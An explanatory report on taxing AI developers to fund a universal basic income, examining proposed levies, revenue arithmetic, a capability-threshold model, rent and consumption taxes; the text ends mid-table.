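# Taxing AI Developers to Fund a Basic Income: Would It Keep People Economically Relevant?

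## What is the proposal, and what would it mean for people to stay economically relevant?

One proposal for sharing the gains from automation would tax AI developers to fund a basic income. A government would take a large part of what companies earn from selling AI and pay it out to everyone in equal, regular amounts. Most supporters want these payments to replace lost wages. Some also hope that people with money to spend would remain customers, that firms would keep making what those customers want, and that AI developers would keep training their systems to help.

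Consider an example with invented figures. An insurer employs 100 claims handlers at $60,000 a year each. It dismisses them and buys the same work from an AI developer for $1 million a year. The insurer saves $5 million of its old $6 million wage bill, which becomes profit or lower premiums for its customers. Suppose much the same happens across a country of 10 million people, until its AI developers have a taxable income of $200 billion. A 30 per cent tax on that income raises $60 billion, or $6,000 a year for each resident. Everyone, from the former claims handlers to the insurer's chief executive, then receives $500 a month, which the handlers spend on rent, food and perhaps insurance.

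Andrew Yang, the American politician who built his 2020 presidential campaign around basic income, proposes in *Tax the Bots* to stop taxing labour, start taxing AI, and spend the money on a basic income, among other things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI causes large job losses and permanently lowers the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could then finance a basic income. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) led with the call for a tax and put the condition further down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported basic income for years but now prefers to give people access to computing power rather than cash, according to Axios'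 *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

### What AI developers sell and what people would receive

An AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. It trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, gradually changing the numbers until the program gives useful answers. Customers usually send requests to the developer's data centres and get answers back, without receiving the program itself. Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription, while firms that build AI into their own products tend to pay by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already measure how much customers use their models. Governments could therefore tax usage, although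 they could equally tax profits or sales.

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or work requirement. It differs from unemployment benefit, which stops when a person finds a job, and from most welfare payments, which shrink as other income grows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and draws two less obvious consequences from it.

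Equal payments alone do not narrow the dollar gap between incomes. If one person has $20,000 a year and another has $120,000, and each receives $6,000 more, the gap is still $100,000, although the ratio falls from six to a little under five. To narrow the gap, the government has to tax the richer person more, so the choice of tax matters as much as the payment.

The other concerns growth. A fixed payment soon shrinks relative to a growing economy, so the paper considers tying it to total output or the total stock of capital. If the economy in the example grew tenfold and the payment stayed at $500 a month, the recipients' share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it was, even if prices had not changed.

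### How people direct production today

Most people now work for wages and spend most of them. Their spending pays the next round of wages, and firms hire, build and order according to what sells, so nobody has to decide centrally how many bicycles a country needs.

Two numbers describe the two halves of the circle. The first is the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work. In the United States it fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). It averaged 62.4 per cent in the 1980s (Scheid, S&P Global, 2026) and was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The figure of 60 per cent still used in writing on automation is therefore out of date. Scheid attributes the latest drop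 partly to AI, but the share has averaged only 55.5 per cent since the start of 2020, so most of the fall since 2000 must have other causes. A narrower official measure, which counts employees' pay but not the earnings of the self-employed, fell from 53.0 per cent of gross domestic income in 2021 to 50.9 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

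Spending by American consumers accounts for roughly 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces in a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* series puts this spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, 6 per cent more than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation. Consumer spending kept growing while the labour share fell to its record low. People can spend more than they earn by working because they also receive dividends, rents, pensions and benefits, and because they borrow.

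Governments also buy things on people's behalf, such as schools, roads and hospital care. These purchases made up 17.5 per cent of American GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. The figure leaves out cash benefits, and a basic income would count as consumer spending once people had spent it. The human share of demand is the fraction of all spending done by people or directly on their behalf. Consumer spending and government purchases together put it between 85 and 90 per cent in the United States today. Most of the remainder is investment by firms, which build factories and data centres largely because they expect to sell to people later.

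The definition has to include government because consumer spending alone can mislead. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* shows that consumer spending fell from 71.9 per cent of American GDP in 1939 to below 54 per cent in 1942, as factories switched from making cars to making tanks. Shoppers directed much less of the economy than before, but the human share of demand had not collapsed in the same way, because a government that answered to voters had placed the new orders.

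The labour share and the human share of demand can also diverge permanently. In a National Bureau of Economic Research primer on public finance, Korinek and Lockwood study tax systems under transformative AI, meaning AI and robots able to do essentially all economically valuable work. They distinguish two stages. In the first, labour fades as a source of income, but people are still the main consumers. In the second, AI systems themselves absorb a growing part of the economy's resources. In this report's terms, the labour share falls in the first stage, and the human share of demand falls only if the second arrives.

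Economic relevance is the degree to which what people do, buy or own affects what the economy produces. One test is whether production would change if people's wishes changed. For example, if millions of people lost interest in cars and wanted boats, and shipyards would expand as a result, then people are relevant, even if none of them works in a shipyard.

People can become richer while becoming less relevant in this sense. Suppose that people now account for 87 of every 100 units of spending, and that after decades of automated growth they account for 400 out of 2,000. They are more than four times richer, but the share of the economy that serves their demand has fallen from 87 per cent to 20. Whether that should worry anyone depends on what the other 80 per cent is spent on, and on whether people could keep their own share if something else began to compete for the same land and energy.

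### Worker, buyer, owner, voter

A person can matter to an economy in four roles. Workers supply effort that firms need, and they can withhold it. Buyers keep some products on the market and drive others off it. Owners of shares, land or a family business collect profits and have some say over what companies do. Voters choose the governments that tax, spend and make the rules. Voting affects production less directly than the other roles do, mostly by changing who has money and what firms may do with theirs.

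Most adults of working age fill several roles at once, so it is hard to see which one makes them economically relevant. The roles are easier to tell apart in people who fill only some of them. A retired teacher on a state pension has no employer and may own no shares, but she shops and votes, and the supermarket in a town full of retired people stocks what they like. An investor in Norway who owns shares in an American chip company does no work in the United States and has no vote there, but collects part of the profit and can help choose the board. A welfare recipient who is unable to work and has no savings still buys a little and has the same vote as anyone else, but her income lasts only as long as the legislature continues to approve it.

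After full automation, a person living on a basic income would be most like a welfare recipient. She would still buy things and vote, but she would not work, and she would own assets only if she had savings from before. Unlike welfare, the payment would go to everybody, so it would carry no stigma of need. Her claim to it would rest only on the law, whereas a pensioner can also point to decades of contributions.

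Writers disagree about how much it matters if people lose their role as workers. *Universal basic income in an AGI future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people's security depends almost entirely on that role: "Being useful keeps us alive." It says people receive goods and services because others need their work, and that this need protects them more reliably than constitutional rights do. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies to the thesis that people could lose their hold on the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Davidson accepts that people's wages would end, but looks to ownership and taxation to provide income instead. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income comes from capital, which has human owners who could have capable AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn something, governments can tax it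 at more than half and give the proceeds to people.

Davidson adds that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so economic power would probably become very concentrated even if it stayed in human hands. The tax on AI developers is meant to help everyone else. They would use their votes to secure a basic income and stay economically relevant by spending it.

### The argument in six premises

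Set out in full, the hope that the proposal would keep people economically relevant depends on six claims.

1. Automation removes most of the income that people earn by working.
2. A tax on AI developers can replace that income.
3. People who have money remain customers worth serving.
4. Firms therefore make what people want.
5. AI developers therefore train their systems to do what people want.
6. The arrangement lasts.

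Premises 1, 3 and 4 are about economics, premise 5 is about AI training, and premise 6 is about politics. Premise 2 is partly economic, because the money has to exist in a form that a government can tax, and partly political, because a legislature has to vote for the tax.

Premise 1 states the problem. If it is false, people keep their wages and stay relevant as workers, and the rest of the argument is unnecessary. The problem could also be more or less severe. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Ho, describes a severe case in which people who enter the transition with few savings cannot support themselves afterwards, and a milder one in which many well-paid jobs survive but owners of capital receive a much larger share of total income. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, close in meaning to transformative AI.) A basic income might have a purpose in both cases, but it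 would have to support nearly everyone only in the severe one.

Premise 2 calls for a very large sum. If consumer spending of $22.3 trillion is about 70 per cent of American GDP, then GDP is about $32 trillion. Employees now receive about half of that, some $16 trillion a year, in pay and benefits, and a tax that replaced all of it would have to raise a similar amount. Supporters expect the economy to be far bigger by then, and Amodei writes that fast growth should create the tax base. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that a world able to automate all labour would need a global basic income, but most people live in countries with no large AI developer to tax.

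Many supporters of the tax need not claim more than this. Amodei defends the payments as income support and regards meaning and purpose as the more important problem, one that policy cannot directly solve. The further claim that recipients would also steer the economy begins with premise 3. In that premise, "worth serving" is relative, because firms can also sell to wealthy owners, governments and one another. People on a basic income have to be attractive customers compared with these other buyers.

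For premise 4, the most explicit picture is in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026). It describes an economy in which no human takes part in production or management and the goal is to maximise what people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. Purchases then act like votes on what the economy should make, and rich people have more votes than poor people. McAllester suggests that prices would reflect human values better if all consumers had the same basic income. The proposal doesn't meet that condition. In the earlier example, one person ended up with $26,000 and the other with $126,000, so the second still had almost five times as many votes.

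Premise 5 moves from products to the behaviour of AI models. People's wishes could influence that behaviour in two ways. Someone who pays for a chatbot is the developer's customer, so the developer has a direct reason to please her. A policyholder whose insurer uses AI to handle claims is a customer only of the insurer. Her wishes affect the model only if they influence what the insurer asks of the developer and those requests influence training.

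Premise 6 is that the arrangement lasts. The tax has to survive changes of government and companies' efforts to escape it, and the payments have to keep pace with growth. The payments also have to continue after strikes have lost their power, because if premise 1 is right, few employers would then notice if people stopped working.

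## What taxes on AI developers have been proposed, and how much would they raise?

Premise 2 requires a tax large enough to replace wages. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists proposals ranging from a tax on the water data centres use to a tax on layoffs by employers. Those aimed at AI developers mostly tax their revenue, tokens or energy use. Nearly all would spend the money on jobs or displaced workers, and very few would make payments to everyone.

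### The levies on offer

Amodei suggested a "token tax" in a May 2025 interview with Axios, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025), with the proceeds somehow offsetting job losses. A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models. A government can charge it on the number of tokens the models process or on what customers pay. Amodei meant a tax on payments, and Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, gives the rate as 3 per cent of the revenue from model use, so the government would collect $30 on a customer's bill of $1,000.

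Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy drops the earlier number and gives no rate for the taxes it suggests. It proposes income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", not for everyone. In the accompanying policy framework, Anthropic wrote that unprecedented unemployment would call for new sources of tax revenue. It listed basic income as one possible use of the money and said it was less certain about the right answers in this area.

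Others have been more willing to tax usage now. Wossnig describes several ideas from 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token that AI providers would pay. Mallory McMorrow, while running for the Senate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan to protect workers, to finance an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, wants to add 10 per cent to what customers pay for tokens and reserve the money for displaced workers.

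Bill Gates has joined them with a call to tax both tokens and robots. OnLabor explains the reasoning: an employer owes payroll tax on a worker but none on a machine or a model that does the same job. (Businesses can deduct wages as well as AI bills from their taxable profits, so the payroll tax is the main difference for a company that rents its AI by the token.)

Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres consume and invest the proceeds in workers. The data centre's operator, often a cloud company that rents computers to the developer, would presumably pay first. Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that Senator Ron Wyden proposes to limit tax benefits for new data centres and add an excise tax that would help nearby communities and workers. Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a "progressive non-deductible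 excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Kumaresan (2026) in *AI Tax Coming*. Companies could not subtract a non-deductible tax from their profits when working out their ordinary tax bill.

The most detailed plan is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced in the U.S. House on 6 August 2026. Each large AI company would pay 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, whichever was higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) in Fortune. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that using both measures would keep companies from gaming the system.

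These rates apply while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 per cent. They increase if unemployment goes higher, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Some AI models are free to download, so a business can run them without paying any developer. A business that used such a model to cut its workforce costs would owe the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, from Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026).

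All of the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration rather than to a basic income. The agency would give grants to states, cities, schools and non-profits to hire people for construction, child care, elder care and other public work. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the jobs would be for at least 30 hours a week and come with health insurance. People who could not work, or did not want to, would receive nothing from the fund.

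Casar wrote in *The American Prospect* that the tax should slow job losses and pay for the jobs programme. These aims partly conflict, because a tax that persuades employers to keep their staff also reduces the AI sales it is meant to tax. Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers have argued about which tax to choose before deciding what it is for. The purpose of a tax that funds a basic income is to raise revenue, and by that standard a levy that changes nobody's behaviour is better than one that saves many jobs.

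Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data, as Leahey (2026) pointed out in October. Kilobytes measure the size of data, and a short answer takes up very few of them even if it saves a company a lawyer's fee. An earlier Kelly proposal left the tax base open, with options including the AI industry's profits or revenue, according to the Tax Foundation.

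All these bills predate the November 2026 elections, and Congress had passed none of them by early December. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Voters may be receptive, as Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 per cent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

Older plans targeted wealth and extreme profits, and focused more on paying everyone. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the market value of companies above a certain size, paid in shares, and on the value of private land, paid in cash. Every adult citizen would have received an equal part, which Altman expected to be worth about $13,500 a year within a decade. The estimate was that high because the tax covered all large companies and nearly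 all private land, whether or not they were connected to AI. Today the main American bill intended to lead to payments for everyone is Senator Bernie Sanders' one-off 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give the public shares in them.

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract rather than a tax. An AI developer would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's output. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so the main obligation would begin only once a single company made over $1 trillion in annual profit. No company makes that much today, so the promise costs little to make, which was part of its appeal, but it also raises no money.

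### What a payment to everyone costs

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month, would cost about $3.2 trillion. That is a tenth of GDP and a fifth of what employees now receive in pay and benefits. Someone living alone with no other income would still be below the federal poverty line.

Such a payment would require the federal government to collect roughly 60 per cent more in taxes than it did in 2025. Critics often say it would nearly double federal taxes, a claim that comes from a 2019 paper co-written by Berkeley economist Jesse Rothstein, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*. That was fair at the time, but federal revenue has since grown from about $3.5 trillion in 2019 to more than $5 trillion in 2025.

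The $3.2 trillion is a gross cost, and a government can recover much of it. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax costs the government nothing. Before Switzerland voted on a basic income in 2016, the Swiss government calculated the cost of paying every adult 2,500 francs a month and every child 625. The total was 208 billion francs a year, about 30 per cent of Swiss GDP. The new payment would have replaced 55 billion francs of existing benefits. Deducting the basic income from people's earnings would have covered another 128 billion. That left only 25 billion to find from savings or other taxes. (Voters rejected the plan by 77 per cent to 23.)

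This method works only while people have earnings. Without wages, the Swiss shortfall would have been 153 billion francs, six times as large. A scheme that tops up only low incomes has the same weakness. It costs far less than a basic income today, but after full automation almost everyone without substantial savings would have a low income, so their costs would converge. The gross cost is the right figure for a basic income funded only by a tax on AI developers.

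The tax would also have to replace lost revenue from existing taxes. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, as Ramzanali notes. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, expects tax revenue in developed countries to fall by 15 per cent in its worst-case scenario for job displacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. If all wages disappeared, the United States would lose much more than 15 per cent of its revenue unless it taxed capital more heavily, and it would still have to pay for schools, pensions and an army.

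### What the levies would raise

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. Divided among 270 million adults, all of that revenue would come to only about $185 each per year.

| Tax | Raised per year | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent of OpenAI's revenue | $1.5 billion | $5.56 |
| 10 per cent of OpenAI's revenue | $5 billion | $18.52 |
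| All of OpenAI's revenue | $50 billion | $185 |
| For comparison: a basic income of $12,000 | $3,240 billion | $12,000 |

Taxing OpenAI's large competitors as well would add little. Each additional $100 billion of AI revenue, taxed at 3 per cent, would raise $11 a year per adult. To fund the whole basic income, a 3 per cent levy would require $108 trillion in sales, which is more than three times American GDP and more than the industry could plausibly reach. Neither Amodei nor Casar proposed 3 per cent as a way to pay everyone $12,000, but the levy would be small even for Casar's jobs programme. If each job cost $60,000 a year, the $1.5 billion from OpenAI would pay for 25,000 jobs.

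A tax on profits would currently raise less than a tax on sales. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make losses and so owe no federal corporate income tax. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. Even a 90 per cent profits tax would have raised nothing from OpenAI that quarter. American law also lets companies deduct past losses from up to 80 per cent of later taxable income, so the tax may raise little in their first profitable years.

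Most of the money in AI is currently outside companies like OpenAI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from selling chips and computing power and from products that distribute AI. Ramzanali puts their combined federal tax breaks at $75 billion for 2025, 1.5 times OpenAI's annual revenue. Ending those breaks would raise almost $280 per adult, which is far short of $12,000 but 50 times what the 3 per cent levy on OpenAI would raise.

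Supporters can reply that today's revenue is irrelevant because the tax is meant for a time when AI has replaced many workers. Common Dreams quotes Casar as saying that if AI use grows quickly and drives layoffs, "the revenue from an AI tax would go up too." Revenue would rise in that case, but perhaps by much less than wages fall.

In the earlier example, an insurer dismisses 100 claims handlers on $60,000 each and pays an AI developer $1 million to do their work. A 3 per cent levy on the developer's revenue raises $30,000, or $300 a year for each handler. A 10 per cent surcharge raises $1,000 each. Most of the gain is the $5 million that the insurer saves, which a tax on the developer's sales does not cover.

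Meanwhile the government has lost the handlers' taxes. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tax takes about a third of what a worker costs an employer, as Wossnig notes. On a wage bill of $6 million that is $2 million. If the insurer keeps its whole saving as profit and pays the 21 per cent federal rate on it, $1.05 million comes back. Together with the levy, that leaves the government more than $900,000 worse off, before it has paid anyone a basic income. If competition makes the insurer cut its premiums instead, policyholders benefit, but much of the $1.05 million disappears as well. (The handlers may find other jobs and pay tax on those, but the proposal is meant for the case in which they don't.)

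Suppose that, nationally, AI replaced all $16 trillion of American employees' pay and developers charged a sixth of the wages they replaced, as in the example. Their sales would be about $2.7 trillion. A 3 per cent levy on those sales would provide about $300 a year per adult, and even taking all of the revenue would provide less than $10,000. AI that cheap would surely find many new uses, so sales could grow well beyond this. Still, large-scale automation need not bring developers as much revenue as the wages it replaces, because more of the gain goes to customers as developers compete harder on price.

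Developers might instead keep prices high. In Wossnig's simulation of an automating economy, AI earns an economic rent, which is income beyond what was needed to attract the investment. The rent is about an eighth of total output in the cautious case, a quarter if it rises with automation, and close to half in the extreme case. These shares are assumptions that drive the simulation's results, and nobody has measured them. An eighth of today's American GDP of $32 trillion is $4 trillion, and funding the basic income would require taxing that rent at about 80 per cent. If the rent were a quarter of GDP, a 40 per cent tax would be enough.

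Economic growth would also make the payment easier to fund. If GDP tripled and the payment stayed at $12,000, a tax of about 27 per cent on the smaller rent would cover it, although recipients would by then be far behind the rest of the economy. The money could therefore be raised, but it would take a tax of several tens of per cent on very large profits, and no proposal now before Congress would create a permanent source of income like that.

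### How capable would AI have to be?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how productive AI must become before its earnings can pay for a basic income. The payment is again $12,000 per adult, which Nayebi puts at 11 per cent of GDP.

The model treats the economy as a large set of tasks. Machines and software do 42 per cent of them and people do the rest, and no new kinds of work ever appear. Nayebi chose that last assumption as a worst case. AI raises the productivity of the automated tasks by a factor called γ (gamma), which starts at 1 in 2025. The government receives a fixed share of what automated capital earns, after operating costs, and its budget balances when

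basic income as a share of GDP = public share × (1 − operating costs) × capital's share of GDP.

Nayebi sets the public share at 14.5 per cent, the middle of an official estimate of the federal tax rate that American companies actually pay. Nayebi also assumes that operating costs absorb about 60 per cent of AI's gross earnings, based on an estimate of OpenAI's margins. With these values, AI can fund the basic income once automated tasks are five to six times as productive as before AI. Raising the public share to a third lowers that threshold to about three times, but raising it beyond a half helps little more. If AI's capability doubled every year, it would cross the five-to-six-times threshold around 2028. If it doubled every two, five or ten years, it would do so in 2031, 2038 or 2052 respectively.

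The headline threshold cannot be right, because it requires capital to earn more than the whole of GDP. With a public share of 14.5 per cent, of which 40 per cent remains after costs, the government receives 5.8 per cent of what capital earns. For that to equal 11 per cent of GDP, capital would have to earn 190 per cent of GDP. The formula allows this because it sets no upper limit on capital's share as γ rises. With Nayebi's values, the share starts at about 14 per cent and passes 100 per cent when γ is roughly 3.6, well below the threshold.

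The lower threshold passes the check because, with a public share of a third, capital would have to earn a little over 80 per cent of GDP, which is high but possible in a heavily automated economy. On Nayebi's cost assumptions, the government would need at least 27.5 per cent of capital's earnings to pay for the basic income, even if people earned nothing from work. Current tax rates could therefore never fund it, however good AI became.

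I would also put little weight on γ itself.

In the model, automated and human tasks complement each other. Better machines would therefore normally make automated output cheaper and shift spending towards work that only people can do, reducing capital's share of income. Nayebi acknowledges that multiplying capital's productivity directly would have this effect, and instead lets AI increase the weight of automated tasks in the economy, which guarantees that capital's share rises as AI improves. Oddly, this choice also makes total output fall as γ rises if the amounts of capital and labour stay the same.

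The dates are even less reliable, because nobody knows how fast γ grows. Nayebi cites a doubling time of seven months for the length of software tasks AI can complete, and derives one of about nine years from how well language models predict text. Neither measures productivity across the economy.

Nayebi's result about competition is more robust. A monopolist or a few firms can keep prices above cost, which leaves more profit for the government to take, but most of that advantage disappears once there are about five firms. A government that relied on AI profits to pay its citizens would therefore have reason to tolerate a concentrated industry. Those citizens would then pay higher prices for anything made with AI.

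### The gap when AI is only just cheaper than people

Another objection is that AI could put people out of work before the economy gains much from replacing them. When AI first becomes able to replace a worker, it probably costs only slightly less than the worker does. Suppose a claims handler costs $60,000 a year and the AI costs $59,000, nearly all of it for chips, buildings and electricity. The employer has a reason to switch, but switching frees only $1,000 a year that could be taxed to support the handler. Years later the AI may cost $5,000, which would free $55,000 a year.

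The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't imply mass dismissal if wages can adjust. A handler who accepts $59,000 keeps the job and loses $1,000. If the AI's cost later falls to $30,000, the wage falls to match and the employer saves $30,000 per job. The wage and the saving always add up to the original $60,000, so a government able to tax the entire saving could restore the handler's income. In practice, governments can tax only part of the saving. Minimum wages and contracts also stop wages from falling far, and many employers would rather dismiss people than halve their pay. The gap arises to the extent that people stop working while their work is still worth nearly as much as before.

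Someone also receives the $59,000. While people still build data centres, make chips and maintain power lines, spending on AI creates work for them, and the government can tax their wages. The economy can also keep producing what it did before the switch to AI. The insurer still settles its claims and farms still grow food, so the shortage is mostly of income for the people dismissed. But data centres compete with households for electricity, land and machinery, which could make some necessities more expensive.

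Jobs will also reach the crossover point at different times. AI may at first cost almost as much as a claims handler, but only a small fraction of that by the time it can replace a surveyor. The savings on the first job could then help support people who lose the second. How long the gap lasts depends on how quickly costs fall. Wossnig cites the critic Dave Friedman's figure that the price per token has dropped about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, AI would go from costing a full wage to costing a tenth of one in about five months. The cost of completing a task falls more slowly, because newer systems often use many more tokens for each one.

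The gap is harder to dismiss for the public budget. When the handler leaves, the government loses about $20,000 in tax, while the total saving is $1,000 and the developer may be making no profit. The government recovers some of this from the people and companies that supply the AI, but probably not all, because current law taxes capital more lightly than labour. A tax on only AI developers' profits would bring in revenue last, after they had covered their costs and deducted their past losses.

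A government could borrow to cover the shortfall and repay the debt once AI becomes cheap. Two years of payments at $12,000 a year would add about $6.5 trillion to the federal debt, a fifth of current GDP, before counting lost payroll and income taxes. Lenders would want to know which tax would fund the repayment.

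## Which tax would still reach the gains as automation deepens?

Lenders would look for a tax whose revenue grows with the automated economy. Revenue from wage taxes would shrink. Revenue from taxes on AI developers would grow only if developers kept a large part of the gains, which is far from certain. The kind of profit taxed also matters, because heavy taxes on some profits would stop companies from building the machines the scheme relies on.

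### Rents and normal returns

Suppose an investor will put $100 million into a data centre only if it makes at least $8 million a year in profit, given the risk. That $8 million is the normal return. If the data centre makes $20 million, the other $12 million is economic rent.

If an investor expects a $20 million profit from a project but would build it for a normal return of $8 million, the other $12 million is rent. A 75 per cent tax on the rent takes $9 million and leaves her $11 million, so she still builds. A 75 per cent tax on the whole profit would leave her only $5 million, so she invests elsewhere and the government collects nothing. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, therefore recommend taxing rents heavily and leaving the normal return untaxed where possible.

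Rents arise where competitors cannot supply more of the same thing. Land is the classic case, and Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and perhaps unique datasets. A company that faces little competition also earns rents, and this lack of competition would probably be the main source of rents for AI developers.

Rents are harder to separate from normal returns than to define. One method is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment at once but gives no deduction for interest. At a rate of 50 per cent, the government in effect pays half of a $100 million investment and later takes half of the $20 million it earns each year. The investor puts in $50 million and receives $10 million a year, so she still earns 20 per cent. A project that would have earned 8 per cent without the tax still earns her 8 per cent with it.

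This works only if the government also pays its half when a company has no profits to deduct the cost from. OpenAI, which still makes losses, would receive a cheque from the Treasury. Voters who expected AI developers to fund a basic income might not be patient if the government began by paying those developers.

Existing corporate taxes already roughly exempt the normal return on investment, because companies can deduct interest and the wear on their equipment. When the law lets companies write off equipment faster than it wears out, the effective tax on a debt-financed investment can be negative.

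Risk makes rents even harder to identify. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion trying to build a leading AI model. Nine fail and the tenth takes in $110 billion. Its $100 billion profit looks like rent, but the ten companies together spent $100 billion and made a profit of only $10 billion. If they had expected a 90 per cent tax on the winner's profit, which would leave only $20 billion of the revenue, none would have invested. A surprise windfall tax cannot undo investments already made, but investors in the next technology would then expect another.

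### A tax on what people spend

In the first of Korinek and Lockwood's two stages, when wages fade but people are still the main consumers, a government that relied on taxing wages would run out of money. In their model, the most it can collect this way, as a share of output, is

labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share),

where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. Take ε to be 0.5. If labour receives half of all income, the ceiling is 40 per cent of output, which the government reaches at a tax rate of 80 per cent. At a labour share of 10 per cent the ceiling is 9.5 per cent of output. At 1 per cent it is just under 1 per cent, even though the best tax rate is by then above 99 per cent. Wages might still rise in dollars if output grew fast enough, but taxes on them would cover a dwindling part of any basic income that kept up with the economy.

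As a replacement, Korinek and Lockwood favour a consumption tax. At a rate of 25 per cent, someone with $100 can buy goods priced at $80 and pay $20 in tax. A 20 per cent tax on the $100 when she earned it would also have left her with $80 to spend. In general, a tax at rate t on spending is equivalent to a tax of t/(1+t) on wages and on the wealth that people own when the tax begins, so a 100 per cent consumption tax takes half of both.

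Saving does not let her avoid the tax, but the tax does not lower her return either. If she waits a year and earns 5 per cent, her $105 buys goods priced at $84, which is 5 per cent more than the $80 of goods she could have bought at the start. A 20 per cent tax on investment income would have cut her return to 4 per cent. The consumption tax therefore preserves the incentive to build new data centres, while reducing what people who already own them can buy with their wealth by a fifth.

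A one-off levy on existing wealth would have much the same effect, but it looks like expropriation, and owners would fear a second levy. An unexpected rise in the consumption tax might cause the same fear, because it is in effect a levy on existing wealth.

Once nobody earns wages, the whole tax falls on wealth. In the model, a government could then raise the rate without limit, pay the revenue back equally and bring everyone close to the same standard of living without discouraging saving. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a theoretical extreme. Long before that point, people would evade the tax or make more things at home to avoid it. Where this keeps the rate down, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best way to redistribute.

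They estimate that replacing all current American taxes, about a quarter of GDP, would take a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, adding the basic income of $12,000 per adult, another tenth of GDP, would raise the rate to a little over 52 per cent.

Recipients would pay this tax too. If shops passed all of it on, the $12,000 would buy goods priced at about $7,900 before tax. A household that spent $1 million a year would pay about $344,000, so the tax and the basic income together would still move a great deal of money from rich to poor. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a tax on capital would move more, because ownership of capital is far more concentrated than spending. An owner who reinvests nearly everything would also pay very little for now. If that became the norm, as in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, governments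 would have to tax AI capital itself.

A token tax can work as a consumption tax if it falls on final use. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot to plan holidays is a consumer, and a tax on the subscription is much like sales tax on a cinema ticket.

An insurer that buys tokens to process claims is using them to produce insurance. Suppose a batch of claims costs $100 to process with AI and $105 with older software. A 10 per cent token tax raises the price of AI to $110, so the insurer chooses the older software. The government collects nothing, and the work uses $5 more of the economy's resources. If the insurer stays with AI, the tax raises its premiums and then the prices of every business that buys insurance. Korinek and Lockwood would prevent this by collecting token taxes through a sales tax or a value-added tax, with business use exempt. They would mostly keep taxes on computing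 hardware or robots for the second stage, because those taxes fall on production from the start.

Under that rule, the insurer that replaced 100 claims handlers would pay no token tax. The government would tax the premiums households pay and tax the insurer's shareholders when they spent their dividends. A well-designed token tax is therefore a small part of a general consumption tax, and the need to raise money is little reason to single out AI developers.

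### Taxing AI for the harm it does

Exempting business use makes sense if that use harms nobody else. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) start from cases where business use does harm others and try to match each harm with a tax.

| Harm | Tax that might fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
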